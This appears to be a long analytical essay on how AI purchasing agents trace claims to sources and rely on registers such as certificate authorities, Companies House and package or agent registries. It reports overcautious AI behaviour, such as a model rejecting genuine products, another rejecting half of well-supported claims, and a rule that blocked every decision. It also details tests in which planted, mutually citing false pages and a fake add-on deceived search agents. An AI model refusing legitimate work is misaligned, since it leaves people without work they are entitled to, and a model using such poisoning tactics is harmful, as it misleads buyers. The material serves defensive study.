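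How many helmets the firm should test depends on what might be wrong. If the factory has changed the plastic for the whole batch, one or two destructive tests will probably reveal it. If one helmet in ten is defective, testing five finds a bad one only about 41 per cent of the time. For a 90 per cent chance, the firm would have to test 22, which would cost 440 at 20 each, plus the laboratory's fee. The agent can arrange the tests and hold back payment until the results arrive, but it shouldn't accept a refund guarantee instead, because the worker wearing the helmet would bear the loss.

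## How well AI agents trace claims to their sources

Where no register covers a fact, such as the strength of 400 particular helmets, an agent has to trace the claim to its source. In the economic models, the choice between tracing and registration depended heavily on how often a careful trace still ends in a loss. Tests from 2025 and 2026 measure many of the mistakes that lead to such losses, but they do not give a single figure for the rate.

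### Six steps from a claim to a decision

Suppose a supplier's page says that its helmet passed an impact test in 2025 and that 40 building firms use it. The agent first splits this into two claims, because a test certificate can support only one of them. It also has to keep each claim's limits of time, place and product. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC have collected examples of failures to keep such limits. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes a case in which ChatGPT reported seven cases of bird flu in the UK and Europe, when the figure covered only the UK.

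The agent then looks for earlier statements of each claim, but it can't open every page. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Cloudflare, a company that routes over 16 per cent of internet traffic, has blocked AI crawlers since July 2025 unless a site permits them. Other pages are behind paywalls. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the study behind the toolkit, reports that Gemini cited a Wikipedia page for a claim about Elon Musk. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a newspaper article that only subscribers could read.

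Next, the agent groups the statements by origin, so that ten copies of one data sheet count once. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) lists the available clues: links and quotations show copying directly, publication dates show who copied whom, and similar wording suggests copying where no link remains. Any of these can be missing or wrong, so the agent can only estimate how the statements were copied.

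An agent also needs to check when each statement was true. Microsoft's Copilot told a Canadian user that NATO had 30 members and correctly cited a 2023 news article, but the alliance had 32 by the time Copilot answered.

The fifth step is to judge how reliable each source is for the specific claim. The laboratory is a good source for the test result but a poor one for the number of customers. Perplexity, an AI search service, once based part of an answer about Tesla on a satirical column without mentioning that it was satire.

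Finally, the agent decides whether to act, ask a person or refuse. Assistants seldom refuse, even when the evidence is thin. In the EBU's study, they declined 17 of 3,113 questions. In another case, Perplexity found no mention of a disputed event in a Georgian broadcaster's coverage and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, it had not happened.

### Whether the cited pages support the answer

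*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on how agents handle evidence, separates five questions that existing systems often treat as one: whether an answer has a citation, whether the source is relevant, whether the source supports the claim, whether it contradicts the claim, and whether the answer leaves out evidence. A user who doesn't open the cited page can answer only the first question.

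For the EBU's study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated 2,709 answers from May and June 2025 and found a significant problem in 45 per cent. In 31 per cent, the sourcing had a significant problem, for example because the cited page did not contain the claim or because the assistant gave no source at all. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, while the other three assistants had them in 15 to 24 per cent, or about 18 per cent on average.

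The BBC had run an earlier round in December 2024. Among answers the BBC rated itself, the share with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 per cent in about six months. The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants, so the real improvement may have been larger. The broadcasters were also judging products that compete with them for readers. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still relying on the October 2025 figures in July 2026. By then, 10 per cent of people in a large international survey used chatbots for news, up from 7 per cent a year earlier.

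In a larger and more recent test, *Verified Misguidance* (May 2026), Seo, Jeong and colleagues put 11,200 questions from 28 specialist question-and-answer sites to ten search-capable models from five companies. They downloaded the cited pages and, after checking a language model's ratings against human ratings, used it to compare each citing sentence with its source. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6 per cent misrepresented the source, usually because the source did not contain the claim. The rate ranged from 12.3 per cent for Claude Haiku to 44.9 per cent for the worst model.

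Small error rates add up in long answers. Claude Sonnet misrepresented 13.1 per cent of its sources, but it gave about 13 citations per answer, so 62.9 per cent of its answers had at least one error of this kind. If the errors were independent, the share would have been about 83 per cent, so the errors probably cluster in certain answers. An agent that finds one bad citation should therefore recheck the rest.

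Seo and colleagues could download only 58 per cent of the distinct pages. They call their failure rates lower bounds because many of the missing pages were forums, which are often poor sources. This argument is fair for the choice of sources but weaker for accuracy, because a correct citation would have looked false if the page had changed since the model read it or if the download had missed part of the text.

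More searching doesn't make AI agents' sourcing reliable. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a test of 14 models, found that deeper searches lowered factual accuracy, while surface measures of citation quality stayed steady. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) compared eight ordinary search models with two deep research agents, which run many searches to write one long report. The agents invented 10.7 per cent of the web addresses they cited, and the search models invented 4.8 per cent. Google's agent cited about 113 addresses per question and invented 13.3 per cent of them, or about 15 per report. OpenAI's agent cited 41 per question and invented one or two.

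An agent can easily check whether a link opens, but a dead link doesn't prove the model invented the source. Seo and colleagues describe an answer about climate change that cited an excellent source, the US government's national assessment, at a site the government had shut down months earlier.

### Telling copies from independent sources

In a test published in November 2026, Jiao and colleagues measured whether models detect when several pages rest on one weak source. They wrote 100 scenarios about invented people, places and events. In one, five pages date a town's founding to 1204, but all of them depend on an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. In 96 matching scenarios, at least two independent original records support the claim. A model failed if it stated the guess as an established fact.

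Seven of the twelve models failed in 29 to 96 per cent of the weak scenarios. The other five failed in at most 5 per cent and accepted 79 to 100 per cent of the well-supported claims, so they were not simply refusing everything.

The weak scenarios gave the models two clues, the pattern of citations and the forum writer's own admission. To separate these clues, Jiao and colleagues rewrote every page in the same neutral style and made 100 pairs of scenarios that differed in only two citations. In one version all the pages led back to a single origin, and in the other to two. The table shows, for some of the models, how many times out of 100 they stated the claim as fact.

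| Model | Origin admits to guessing | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| o3 | 5 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 68 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96 | 99 | 99 |

Of the twelve models, only GPT-5.5, Opus and o3 changed their answers decisively when the citations changed. Sonnet and Haiku had done well on the first test because they reacted to the admission of guesswork. A forger would leave out that admission, so the neutral pages are a better guide to how these two would handle a forgery. Opus erred the other way, rejecting half of the claims that had two independent origins.

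A model may find a claim's origin and still not use it. Given an explicit map of which page cited which, GPT-4o mini still stated the guess as fact in 22 of 30 scenarios. When told outright that the claim rested on one weak source, it did so in none. The six worst models usually justified their confidence by pointing to agreement among several sources.

These scenarios are easier than the real web in one respect, because every page shows what it cites. The test also left out the newest models available in late 2026, which may do better, since the strongest recent models did best.

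### Which sources agents choose

An agent can describe a source accurately even when that source is unsuitable for the subject. Seo and colleagues asked specialists to rate how suitable different kinds of publication are for each subject. A personal blog, for example, might be acceptable for a cooking question but not a medical one. By these ratings, 27.1 per cent of citations came from unsuitable sources. For most models, the rate on subjects such as health and money was nearly double the rate on other subjects. Blogs and social media supplied 29.2 per cent of all citations, company sites 21.1 per cent, official institutions 17.5 per cent and research 8.8 per cent.

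Models that chose more suitable sources tended to misrepresent them more often. GPT-5 chose the fewest unsuitable sources, 8.0 per cent, but misrepresented 42.3 per cent of its sources. Claude Haiku misrepresented the fewest, but 30.1 per cent of the sources it chose were unsuitable. The company that made the model explained 96 per cent of the variation in suitability, which Seo and colleagues attribute mainly to each company's search system. If they are right, a buyer who moves to a larger model from the same company will get much the same sources.

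Models can give the same answer while citing sources of very different quality. All ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs and misrepresented 80 to 100 per cent of them. An agent that checks its answer only against another agent's answer would miss this difference.

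### False pages that change an answer or an action

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether planted false pages could deceive 13 models. Each model answered each of 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology once with ordinary search results and six times with results that included false pages promoting a particular product or service. The attack succeeded if the model recommended that product or service.

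On average, 13.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded. None of the 264 attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded, compared with 0.8 per cent of those on GPT-5.4 mini and 31.4 per cent of those on Gemini 3 Flash. These rates cover cases where the false pages had already reached the search results, so they don't show how often such attacks succeed on the open web.

Tricks aimed at the software that reads a page rarely worked, but false evidence succeeded much more often. One page posing as an institution succeeded in 14.2 per cent of cases, several pages that seemed to agree independently in 24.8 per cent, and a set of pages that cited one another in 37.2 per cent. With Gemini 3 Flash, seemingly independent agreement succeeded 39 per cent of the time with one false source, 55 per cent with two and 77 per cent with three. Repeating the same source made almost no difference, as it should, but a forger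 could get round this by making the pages look different.

When the false pages cited one another, 15 per cent of the failed attacks still moved the answer noticeably towards the false claim. Models also judged their own mistakes poorly. After successful attacks on consumer technology questions, they rated the credibility of their answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average, while a separate model that did not know about the attack rated it at 0.30.

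Chen and colleagues also tested a case where the answer leads directly to an action. They asked which add-on an AI agent should install for tasks such as payroll, and planted three false sources recommending one that did not exist. Across 18 cases, GPT-5.4 mini recommended the fake add-on 17 times, GPT-5.5 16 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never. But in ten cases with no planted sources, Sonnet never gave a useful answer. In eight it rejected a genuine product or a genuine way of extending it, so an honest new supplier would have trouble selling to an agent that cautious.

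GPT-5.5 did very well in Jiao and colleagues' scenarios, where it could follow the citations back and count the origins. It did badly in Chen and colleagues' test, where the false pages did not cite each other and nothing in them showed that one person had made them all, so they looked like three separate origins.

Instructions to examine sources carefully helped, but not enough, cutting the attack success rate from 31.4 to 24.6 per cent on Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4 to 6.1 per cent on MiniMax-M2.7. Running Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw, a ready-made agent program, raised the success rate of pages posing as institutions by 31.8 percentage points, but the same program made two other models safer against such pages. Operators therefore need to test a model together with the software it runs in.

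### Records that travel with a claim

Some provenance comes with the claim, so the agent doesn't have to reconstruct it. The signed history in a photograph's Content Credentials settles some questions about copying and dating. But a claim about a helmet is usually a sentence on a web page, and anyone who retypes the sentence loses the signature. *Towards an Agent-First Web* proposes signed records for ordinary web text that would also state what each page derives from. Seo and colleagues' collection of 231,105 downloaded pages would be useful for counting how many carry signatures now, but their ratings cover only purpose, source type and accuracy.

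PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, provides a common vocabulary for such histories. It describes things, the activities that produced them, and the people or organisations responsible. A PROV record could link a certificate to the impact test that produced it, the test to the named laboratory that carried it out, and the product page to the certificate it derives from. An agent could follow these links instead of guessing from dates and wording. However, a PROV record doesn't prove the history it describes. A forger can write an equally tidy unsigned record, and even a signed record can be false.

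Governments have begun to require labels on AI-generated content. China has had such rules since September 2025, according to Otsuka and colleagues. These labels help an agent judge how a page was made, but not whether it is accurate, since both AI systems and people can write correct or false product descriptions.

Provenance records are also useful inside an agent system, where one agent uses another's work as evidence. Jiao and colleagues showed that warnings about weak origins are easily lost between steps. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised that a claim's origin was weak in 97 of 100 cases. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers stated the claim as fact. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict on the origin as a separate label reduced this to 3.

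The researchers then had Claude Opus judge each claim once and passed its verdicts to four cheaper models. These models stated none of 400 weak claims as fact and accepted all 384 well-supported ones. This arrangement resembles first registration, since one capable examiner traces the claim and everyone else relies on the entry. Both also pass on the examiner's errors. When the researchers used a poor examiner that wrongly approved 41 weak claims, the four models repeated the mistake in 159 of 164 cases.

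In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) tested a fuller record, a log of the rules and facts behind each of an agent's decisions. In a small set of invented office tasks, agents with and without the log chose every expected action but differed in whether they cited documents that had no authority. The log was most useful when a rule changed, because it showed which work depended on the old rule, so the agents repeated 3 tasks instead of 18. For web claims, if a laboratory withdrew a certificate, such a log could identify every purchase that had relied on it.

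Salas points out that the log can accurately record a wrong decision about which policy applies. He also added a rule meant to block decisions when required evidence was missing. On new cases prepared separately from the original tests, the rule blocked every case, including those with complete evidence.

CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* describes a new British research centre that wants to let suppliers prove claims without revealing the records behind them. In its example, a manufacturer's agent is considering an unknown supplier whose production, emissions and financial records are confidential. The centre plans to bind data to its source and use cryptographic proofs to show that the data support the claim. It was announced on 9 November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant and has no results yet. Even a perfect proof would depend on the accuracy of the original measurements.

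### Cheaper checks and forged trails

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, checks that are too expensive today could soon be routine. *ProvenanceTrace* (2026), a system that splits answers into single claims and looks for a source for each, checked 26,175 claims in an early trial, though the trial did not compare it with any other system. Assuming each check cost 10 cents, repeating that work would cost about $2,618 at first, $201 a year later and $15 a year after that.

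| | One claim | 26,175 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 cents | $2,618 |
| After one year | 0.77 cents | $201 |
| After two years | 0.06 cents | $15.49 |
| After three years | 0.005 cents | $1.19 |

An agent could then check every sentence it relied on, including those about small purchases. It could also use a stronger model for these checks, because cheaper models are often easier to deceive. In Chen and colleagues' test, false pages deceived Claude Haiku 4.5 in 12.5 per cent of cases and the larger Sonnet in none. GPT-5.4 mini was an exception to this pattern, since it is cheap but was not easily deceived.

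But only the AI's share of the cost falls this fast. Suppose a trace costs 10, of which 7 is for the AI and 3 is for a phone call to the supplier. After one year the trace costs 3.54, and after two years 3.04. The cost can't fall below 3 unless the agent skips the call, which is the check most likely to expose a false invoice.

How much cheap AI reduces losses depends on why traces fail. In the earlier example, an invoice for 8,000 left an expected loss of 240 after a trace, or 3 per cent. Suppose two percentage points of that come from careless or incomplete checking and one from trails that a forger built to survive checking. If AI eliminated the checking errors, the expected loss would fall to 80. Since the trace itself would cost almost nothing, tracing would then be cheaper than the register, which cost 100 in total.

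Forgery also becomes easier. The models that check pages can also write them, and one set of false pages can deceive every agent that searches for the product, while each agent has to do its own checks. If forged trails became twice as common, the expected loss would rise to 160, and the register would again be the better choice unless forgers had also found a way into it.

An agent can't expose a forgery by reading more if the forger wrote everything it can read. Evidence outside the forger's control helps, such as the phone number in an old contract, the firm's own payment history, or a physical test of a helmet. When checking takes fewer resources, an agent should use the resources it saves to gather this kind of evidence.

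### When the agent tries again

Most of Jiao and colleagues' results come from one answer per scenario, so they give little evidence of whether a model would answer the same way again. When the researchers repeated the test three times on the five strictest models, the models' failure rates on weak claims stayed near zero, and the number of well-supported claims they accepted changed by at most 3 out of 96. Changing the wording of the instructions had a larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 79 per cent of the well-supported claims under the standard instructions and 98 per cent under neutral ones. In some of its refusals it had objected to the pages' placeholder web addresses, which existed only because the test was artificial.

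Repeated checks can remove most random mistakes. If a model misjudges a claim 10 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, the majority verdict of five attempts is wrong only about 0.9 per cent of the time. But if 2 per cent of claims have forged provenance that deceives the model every time, the overall error rate falls from 11.8 per cent with one attempt to 2.8 per cent with five, and more attempts can't bring it below 2 per cent.

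Claude Sonnet did not fail in any of 264 attacks, but its true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent. At that rate, a thief who made 50 independent attempts would have roughly a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A purchasing agent should therefore keep a record of claims it has rejected, so that if a new bank account fails the first check, a later pass on the same evidence doesn't release the payment.

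## Digital registers and who pays when they are wrong

Before an AI agent reads a supplier's website, its software consults a register. An attacker can make a web address lead to an impostor's server, so the software asks the server for a certificate, a signed file from a company called a certificate authority that ties the site's domain name to a cryptographic key. Software also relies on registers of companies, program code and, more recently, AI agents, and few register keepers pay when an entry is wrong.

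### How an authority vouches for a site

The site's owner generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and sends the public one to the authority. For the cheapest certificates, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking the applicant to put a particular file on the site. More expensive certificates also name the organisation, which the authority checks first. The authority then signs the certificate with its own private key. When a browser connects, the server proves that it holds the site's private key, and the browser checks the authority's signature.

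The authority's key also has to be verified. Most authorities sign with an intermediate certificate, which is itself signed with a root certificate, and every browser or operating system carries a list of the roots it accepts. Mozilla, Microsoft, Apple and Google's Chrome team each decide which roots to list. Checking a certificate therefore means following a very short chain of title that ends at a register.

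Any authority on the list can normally vouch for any domain, so an attacker needs to defeat only the weakest one. It is as if every county recorder in America could issue titles to land in every other county.

### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, began in 1998 as a venture of notaries, and the Dutch government used its certificates. According to *Black Tulip* (2012), the security company Fox-IT's report on DigiNotar's failure, an intruder broke into its web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem.

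DigiNotar had missed a fraudulent certificate for google.com. For weeks an attacker used it to pose as Google, probably by corrupting the directories computers use to find sites. The scale became clear from the requests browsers sent to DigiNotar's server to check whether the certificate was still valid. They came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran. The number of people affected is uncertain, since a household or office may share one address.

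Fox-IT listed 531 false certificates and could not rule out more. The intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers, which also held the activity logs, and the investigators found signs of tampering. A false certificate could have the same serial number as a genuine one. Since nobody could separate the good entries from the bad, browser makers rejected them all, including the certificates of honest customers. The damage was wider than that from a forged deed, which affects the title to only one plot.

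DigiNotar went bankrupt. CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)*, an entry in a legal database on cyber incidents, says that nobody can calculate the damage. According to the Dutch trade magazine Computable, the Dutch State claimed €8.7 million for new certificates and other costs, but the bankruptcy trustee replied that the company had no money. The trustee blamed the telecoms regulator for ending DigiNotar's registration too hastily, but Rechtbank Rotterdam (2013), the district court that heard his case, held that the regulator had been right to act without allowing time for repairs.

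One guarantee in a private contract did lead to a court award. VASCO, an American security company, had bought DigiNotar in January 2011, and the sellers had promised that the firm had taken all reasonable steps to prevent unauthorised access to its systems. An Amsterdam court found that they had broken this promise. The directors had not fixed faults, such as unencrypted passwords, that experts had warned about in 2009. Computable reports that the court ordered the sellers to repay €3.4 million plus interest, though their lawyer said they were considering an appeal. The promise protected only VASCO, so the people whose traffic the attacker intercepted could not rely on it.

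### A public log that somebody has to watch

Google's engineers developed Certificate Transparency in response to such failures. Authorities submit new certificates to public logs that anyone can read and nobody can secretly rewrite, and the main browsers now refuse certificates without proof of logging. Like deed recording offices, the logs accept false certificates as well as genuine ones, so each domain's owner has to look for entries that shouldn't be there.

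Even well-equipped owners miss certificates issued without their permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes twelve such certificates that an authority called Fina issued between February 2024 and August 2025. They covered 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that tells computers where to find websites. Fina said it had issued them while testing its own process. Cloudflare found no evidence of abuse, but it learned of the certificates from outsiders. In a statement quoted in iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*, Cloudflare said it handled too many certificates for staff to review by hand, and that alerts were so noisy that it had not enabled them for every domain.

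Cheap AI could take over the repetitive work of checking a log for unfamiliar entries, but the owner would still learn of a false certificate only after the authority had issued it.

### Keys that anyone could work out

In October 2026 the logs protected browsers from a worse mistake, but most other software had no such protection. eMudhra, an Indian authority, had created eight intermediate certificates with defective private keys in April 2025. *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) explains the fault. A private key of this type is a number, d, and the public key is d × G, the sum of d copies of a fixed point G on a curve. Computing the public key from d is easy, but finding d from the public key is impractical if d is a random 384-bit number, because there are more than 10¹¹⁵ possibilities.

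All eight of eMudhra's numbers were below 256, and one was 4. Helme, a security researcher, recovered them on his laptop in under a second by calculating 1 × G, 2 × G, 3 × G and so on until a result matched the public certificate. The certificates would have passed every routine format check, since 4 × G is a valid point on the curve.

For about 18 months, anybody could have signed a certificate in eMudhra's name for any website. A researcher reported the keys on 17 October, and Chrome and Firefox blocked the eight certificates the same day. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a site set up to explain the incident, reports that the public logs held no certificates issued under these eight, so browsers that require logging could not have accepted a forgery.

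Most programs other than browsers trust a list of authorities stored on the computer. Helme writes that by default these programs, including the download tool curl and software written in Python, Node, Go and Java, check neither the logs nor whether an authority has revoked a certificate. AI agents often fetch pages with the same tools, so they may be less protected than a person opening the same page in a browser. eMudhra's revocation did not protect such programs, and each needed an update. Slashdot's *As eMudhra Exits Cert Business, Users Face New PKI Trust Decisions* (2026) quotes an analyst who expects many organisations to find that they do not know where their systems decide which certificates to trust. An agent's operator should know which list the agent's software uses, when it was last updated, and whether the software checks the logs.

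eMudhra said that it had revoked the certificates within 14 hours and that nobody had issued site certificates from them, as IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026) reports. But the 14 hours began when an outsider reported a fault that had existed for a year and a half, and the absence of logged certificates shows only that nobody logged one. The company left the business, which had brought in about 1 per cent of its revenue, and offered customers free replacements. Its shares fell 20 per cent, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Exits Global SSL/TLS Certificate Business After Security Flaw* (2026). Shareholders therefore bore a visible loss. Nobody knows whether users of the exposed software bore one too.

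A certificate authority can also follow its rules and certify an impostor. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Google says counterfeit TLS certificates of major services stolen by hackers*, reported that attackers had hijacked three country-code domains (national endings, of which .uk is an example). Authorities test whether an applicant controls a domain, and anyone who has taken over the domain register can pass that test. A title register built on bad deed indexes has the same problem.

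### What the warranties pay for

Many certificate authorities attach a warranty to their certificates, sometimes for large sums. Helme read the terms of several in 2018 for *Do SSL warranties protect you as much as rocks keep tigers away*. The warranty generally pays a customer deceived by a false certificate, not the site owner who bought a genuine one. The warranty that applies is the one on the false certificate, from whichever authority the attacker fooled. A supplier that buys an expensive certificate with a high warranty therefore gives its customers no extra protection against impostors.

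The conditions remove most of the remaining cover. Under SSL.com's *Relying Party Warranty*, the company pays only for fraudulent online card transactions that resulted directly from its negligence in checking the certificate applicant. Under Comodo's *Relying Party Warranty* (2017), a person counts as relying on a certificate only when paying online by credit card. DigiCert's terms, as Helme read them, required the customer to seek a refund elsewhere first and to claim within 60 days of the purchase. Card companies usually refund fraud, so the customer would seldom have anything left to claim. A firm that paid a false invoice by bank transfer would have no claim.

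Customers also have to check the whole chain of certificates before relying on it. Under SSL.com's *Relying Party Agreement*, using a certificate in an online transaction counts as accepting that duty. Helme considered such terms absurd for a person, who would have to type a series of technical commands before every purchase. A program could run them in a moment and keep the results as evidence, so agents might be the first customers able to meet the terms.

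Even valid claims are capped. A paper in the archive of the CA/Browser Forum (2014), where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, records advice that claims from one bad certificate should total no more than $100,000, so that the authority "would not be wiped out". Shared among the 298,140 addresses in the DigiNotar attack, that is about 34 cents each. If one false certificate cost 1,000 firms $8,000 each, the capped payout would cover 1.25 per cent of their losses. Comodo's *SSL Relying Party Warranty* pays claims in the order they arrive, so under such a cap the first twelve firms would recover everything, the thirteenth would recover half and the other 987 would get nothing.

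Helme asked authorities for examples of successful claims and found no documented payout. Authorities don't publish claims figures, so a few claims may have gone unnoticed. The English land registry does publish what it pays and why.

### Companies House

An agent checking whether a British supplier exists will probably query Companies House, the United Kingdom's register of companies. On that one question, the register works much like a Torrens register, because registration creates the company and the Companies Act 2006 makes the certificate of incorporation conclusive evidence that the company is duly registered.

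For most of its history, Companies House was a recording office for information about directors, addresses, owners and accounts. It accepted properly completed filings, had little power to question them, and warned on its website that it did not verify their accuracy. A businessman demonstrated the weakness by registering a company with Vince Cable, then business secretary, as a director. In 2018 a court fined him for it, in what the government called the first prosecution of its kind.

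The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave the registrar a duty to promote accurate records. Since March 2024 officials have been able to query and reject suspicious filings. Since 18 November 2025 new directors have had to prove their identity, usually through a government service that compares their face with a passport or other document. People who control a company must do the same. Existing directors had a transition year, and most could wait until their company's next annual statement. The government expected six to seven million people to need checks.

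Because of that staggered timetable, the first year offers little evidence of whether the checks reduce fraud. They should stop people from using a minister's name or an invented one. They won't stop a real person from lending their name to somebody else's company for a fee, and they don't show that a company trades or makes helmets. A verified director is mainly useful to the purchasing agent as someone the firm could pursue.

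In 2009 Companies House recorded a court's winding-up order for Taylor & Son against the wrong company, Taylor & Sons, a Welsh engineering firm more than a century old. Suppliers and lenders lost confidence, and Taylor & Sons, which had been healthy, went into administration within two months. In 2015 the High Court held that the registrar had owed the company a duty of care. That duty protects the company that the register wrongly describes, so the ruling does not help a customer who loses money by believing a false entry. A Torrens fund similarly favours the owner.

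### Packages, tools and agents

Programmers and now AI agents install ready-made code from package registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) compares what such registries check. Maven Central, used for Java, requires a cryptographic signature on every item. Npm and PyPI let almost anyone publish after light checks, whereas CRAN, which serves the statistical language R, reviews submissions by hand, as does Apple's App Store. A signature or a login shows which account published the code, but not whether the code is safe.

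Attackers therefore go after the accounts. In September 2025 they tricked the maintainer of several popular npm packages into revealing his login, then published versions that diverted cryptocurrency payments. Later that month a self-spreading program stole other publishers' credentials and used them to infect more packages. The registry correctly recorded which account published each version, much as a county clerk might file a forged deed. Pautsch and colleagues cite research showing that a small number of accounts control most npm packages, so one stolen login can affect many users.

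Registries of tools and agents add a layer on top of package registries such as npm and PyPI. The MCP Registry lists tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside software. According to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025), publishers log in through the code-hosting site GitHub. To use a name based on a company's domain, they must also place a code in the domain's public records. The MCP Registry stores only descriptions of the tools and does not scan their code, which is usually hosted in a package registry, so its users are exposed to any problems the package registry missed.

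Other programs copy the list and serve users from their copies, so an agent may also miss a recent change, as buyers in Hawaii did when the registration branch was 22 months behind.

A tool that starts out safe can also become harmful later. In September 2025 security researchers found an npm package that imitated an email company's tool for AI agents. Its first fifteen versions were harmless, but the next one sent the package's author a copy of every email. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting agents to an exact version and treating each update as a new registration.

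Agent Name Service (ANS) aims to give agents names that other agents can verify, by tying each agent to a domain, a certificate and a public log. Sine (2026) makes the case for it in the Fortune article *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*. He imagines a supplier that buys the maker of a purchasing agent and quietly adjusts the agent to favour its own products. With ANS, he argues, the agent's customers could see that its ownership or software had changed. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which contributed to the standard and sells domain names.

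His example is hard for ANS because a company can change hands while its domain and keys stay the same, whereas registered land changes hands only through the register. ANS's register will show the new owner only if somebody reports the change or a check uncovers it. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* makes the narrower claim that ANS establishes identity, while "Applications still decide what a peer may do." It also describes the published specifications as drafts.

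AgentHub, a prototype by Pautsch and colleagues, would record more. Each agent's entry links its claimed abilities to evidence for a particular version, and a permanent log shows when somebody has withdrawn or replaced the agent. Searches leave out withdrawn agents by default. Recording withdrawals would help an operator most after a discovery like the one about the email tool, because every agent that consulted the registry would see the withdrawal.

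Pautsch and colleagues set out six requirements for an agent registry, and Singh and colleagues compare five designs on security, authentication, scalability and maintenance. Neither the requirements nor the criteria include compensation. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services, Loosemore (2026) argues that no single badge will make an agent trustworthy and that many agents will carry none. He recommends safeguards on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation before anything unusual, a receipt and a way to undo the result. These measures limit the loss without requiring anyone to promise to pay for it.

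### The European attempt at a guarantee

The European Union comes closest to a guaranteed register of facts about people and companies. Its eIDAS regulation, adopted in 2014 and revised in 2024, governs electronic signatures and other trust services. The revision relies on authentic sources, which are registers that the law or official practice recognises as the primary source for a fact. A population register may be the authentic source for an address, and a professional body's list for a doctor's licence. A supervised company, called a qualified trust service provider, can check a fact against such a source and issue a signed statement of it, called a qualified attestation. The attestation has the same legal effect as a lawful paper certificate.

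People will keep attestations in a digital wallet, usually a phone app, and choose which facts to show. Each member state must offer at least one wallet by the end of 2026, so there is no experience with claims yet. Many private services that must identify their customers securely, such as banks, have about a year after that before they must accept the wallets. Otsuka and colleagues note that the system is designed for citizens, not AI agents. An agent could still read the attestations, for example when a supplier's sales manager presents one to prove that she has the authority to sign for the company.

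The regulation makes a trust service provider liable for damage it causes, deliberately or negligently, by breaking its obligations. Ordinarily the victim has to prove intent or negligence, but a qualified provider has to prove that it did not act deliberately or negligently. A qualified provider must also hold enough money or insurance to meet claims. Both rules would have helped in earlier cases, since DigiNotar's creditors found its account empty and users of website certificates have to prove the authority's negligence themselves.

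The promise is still weaker than a Torrens guarantee. An English claimant can recover for a mistaken entry even if the registry took care, whereas a careful eIDAS provider owes nothing. The provider can also limit its liability if it tells customers in advance and makes the limits recognisable to others. The largest gap is errors in the authentic source, such as a professional body's list that wrongly shows a licence. A provider that copies the list faithfully has probably not been negligent. In England, wrong entries cost the land registry far more than mistakes in copying them, so the eIDAS promise may leave out the most expensive errors.

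A different European rule is more useful for the helmet invoice. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer and warn the customer of a mismatch. If a bank fails to do this and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, it must refund the payment. A bank that did the check owes nothing to a customer who paid despite a warning, and the rule does not make it refund a payment to a thief whose account name happened to match.

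### Insurance for the agent's own mistakes

When no register's keeper will guarantee the facts, a firm can insure its agent, as an American buyer insures a reconstructed title. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling such cover in 2025 with insurers at Lloyd's of London. AIUC, a start-up launched the same year, combines insurance with an audit of the agent against AIUC's own safety standard. Both companies examine the risk before they accept it, as title insurers do.

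The policy's terms decide how much of the risk passes to the insurer. Armilla covers AI that performs worse than was expected when the policy began. Suppose an agent sends 3 per cent of payments to the wrong account from the first day. On 1,000 invoices of 8,000 each, the firm would lose 240,000 and might recover nothing, because the agent's performance had not declined. If the rate rose to 5 per cent, only the extra 160,000 would come from a decline in performance.

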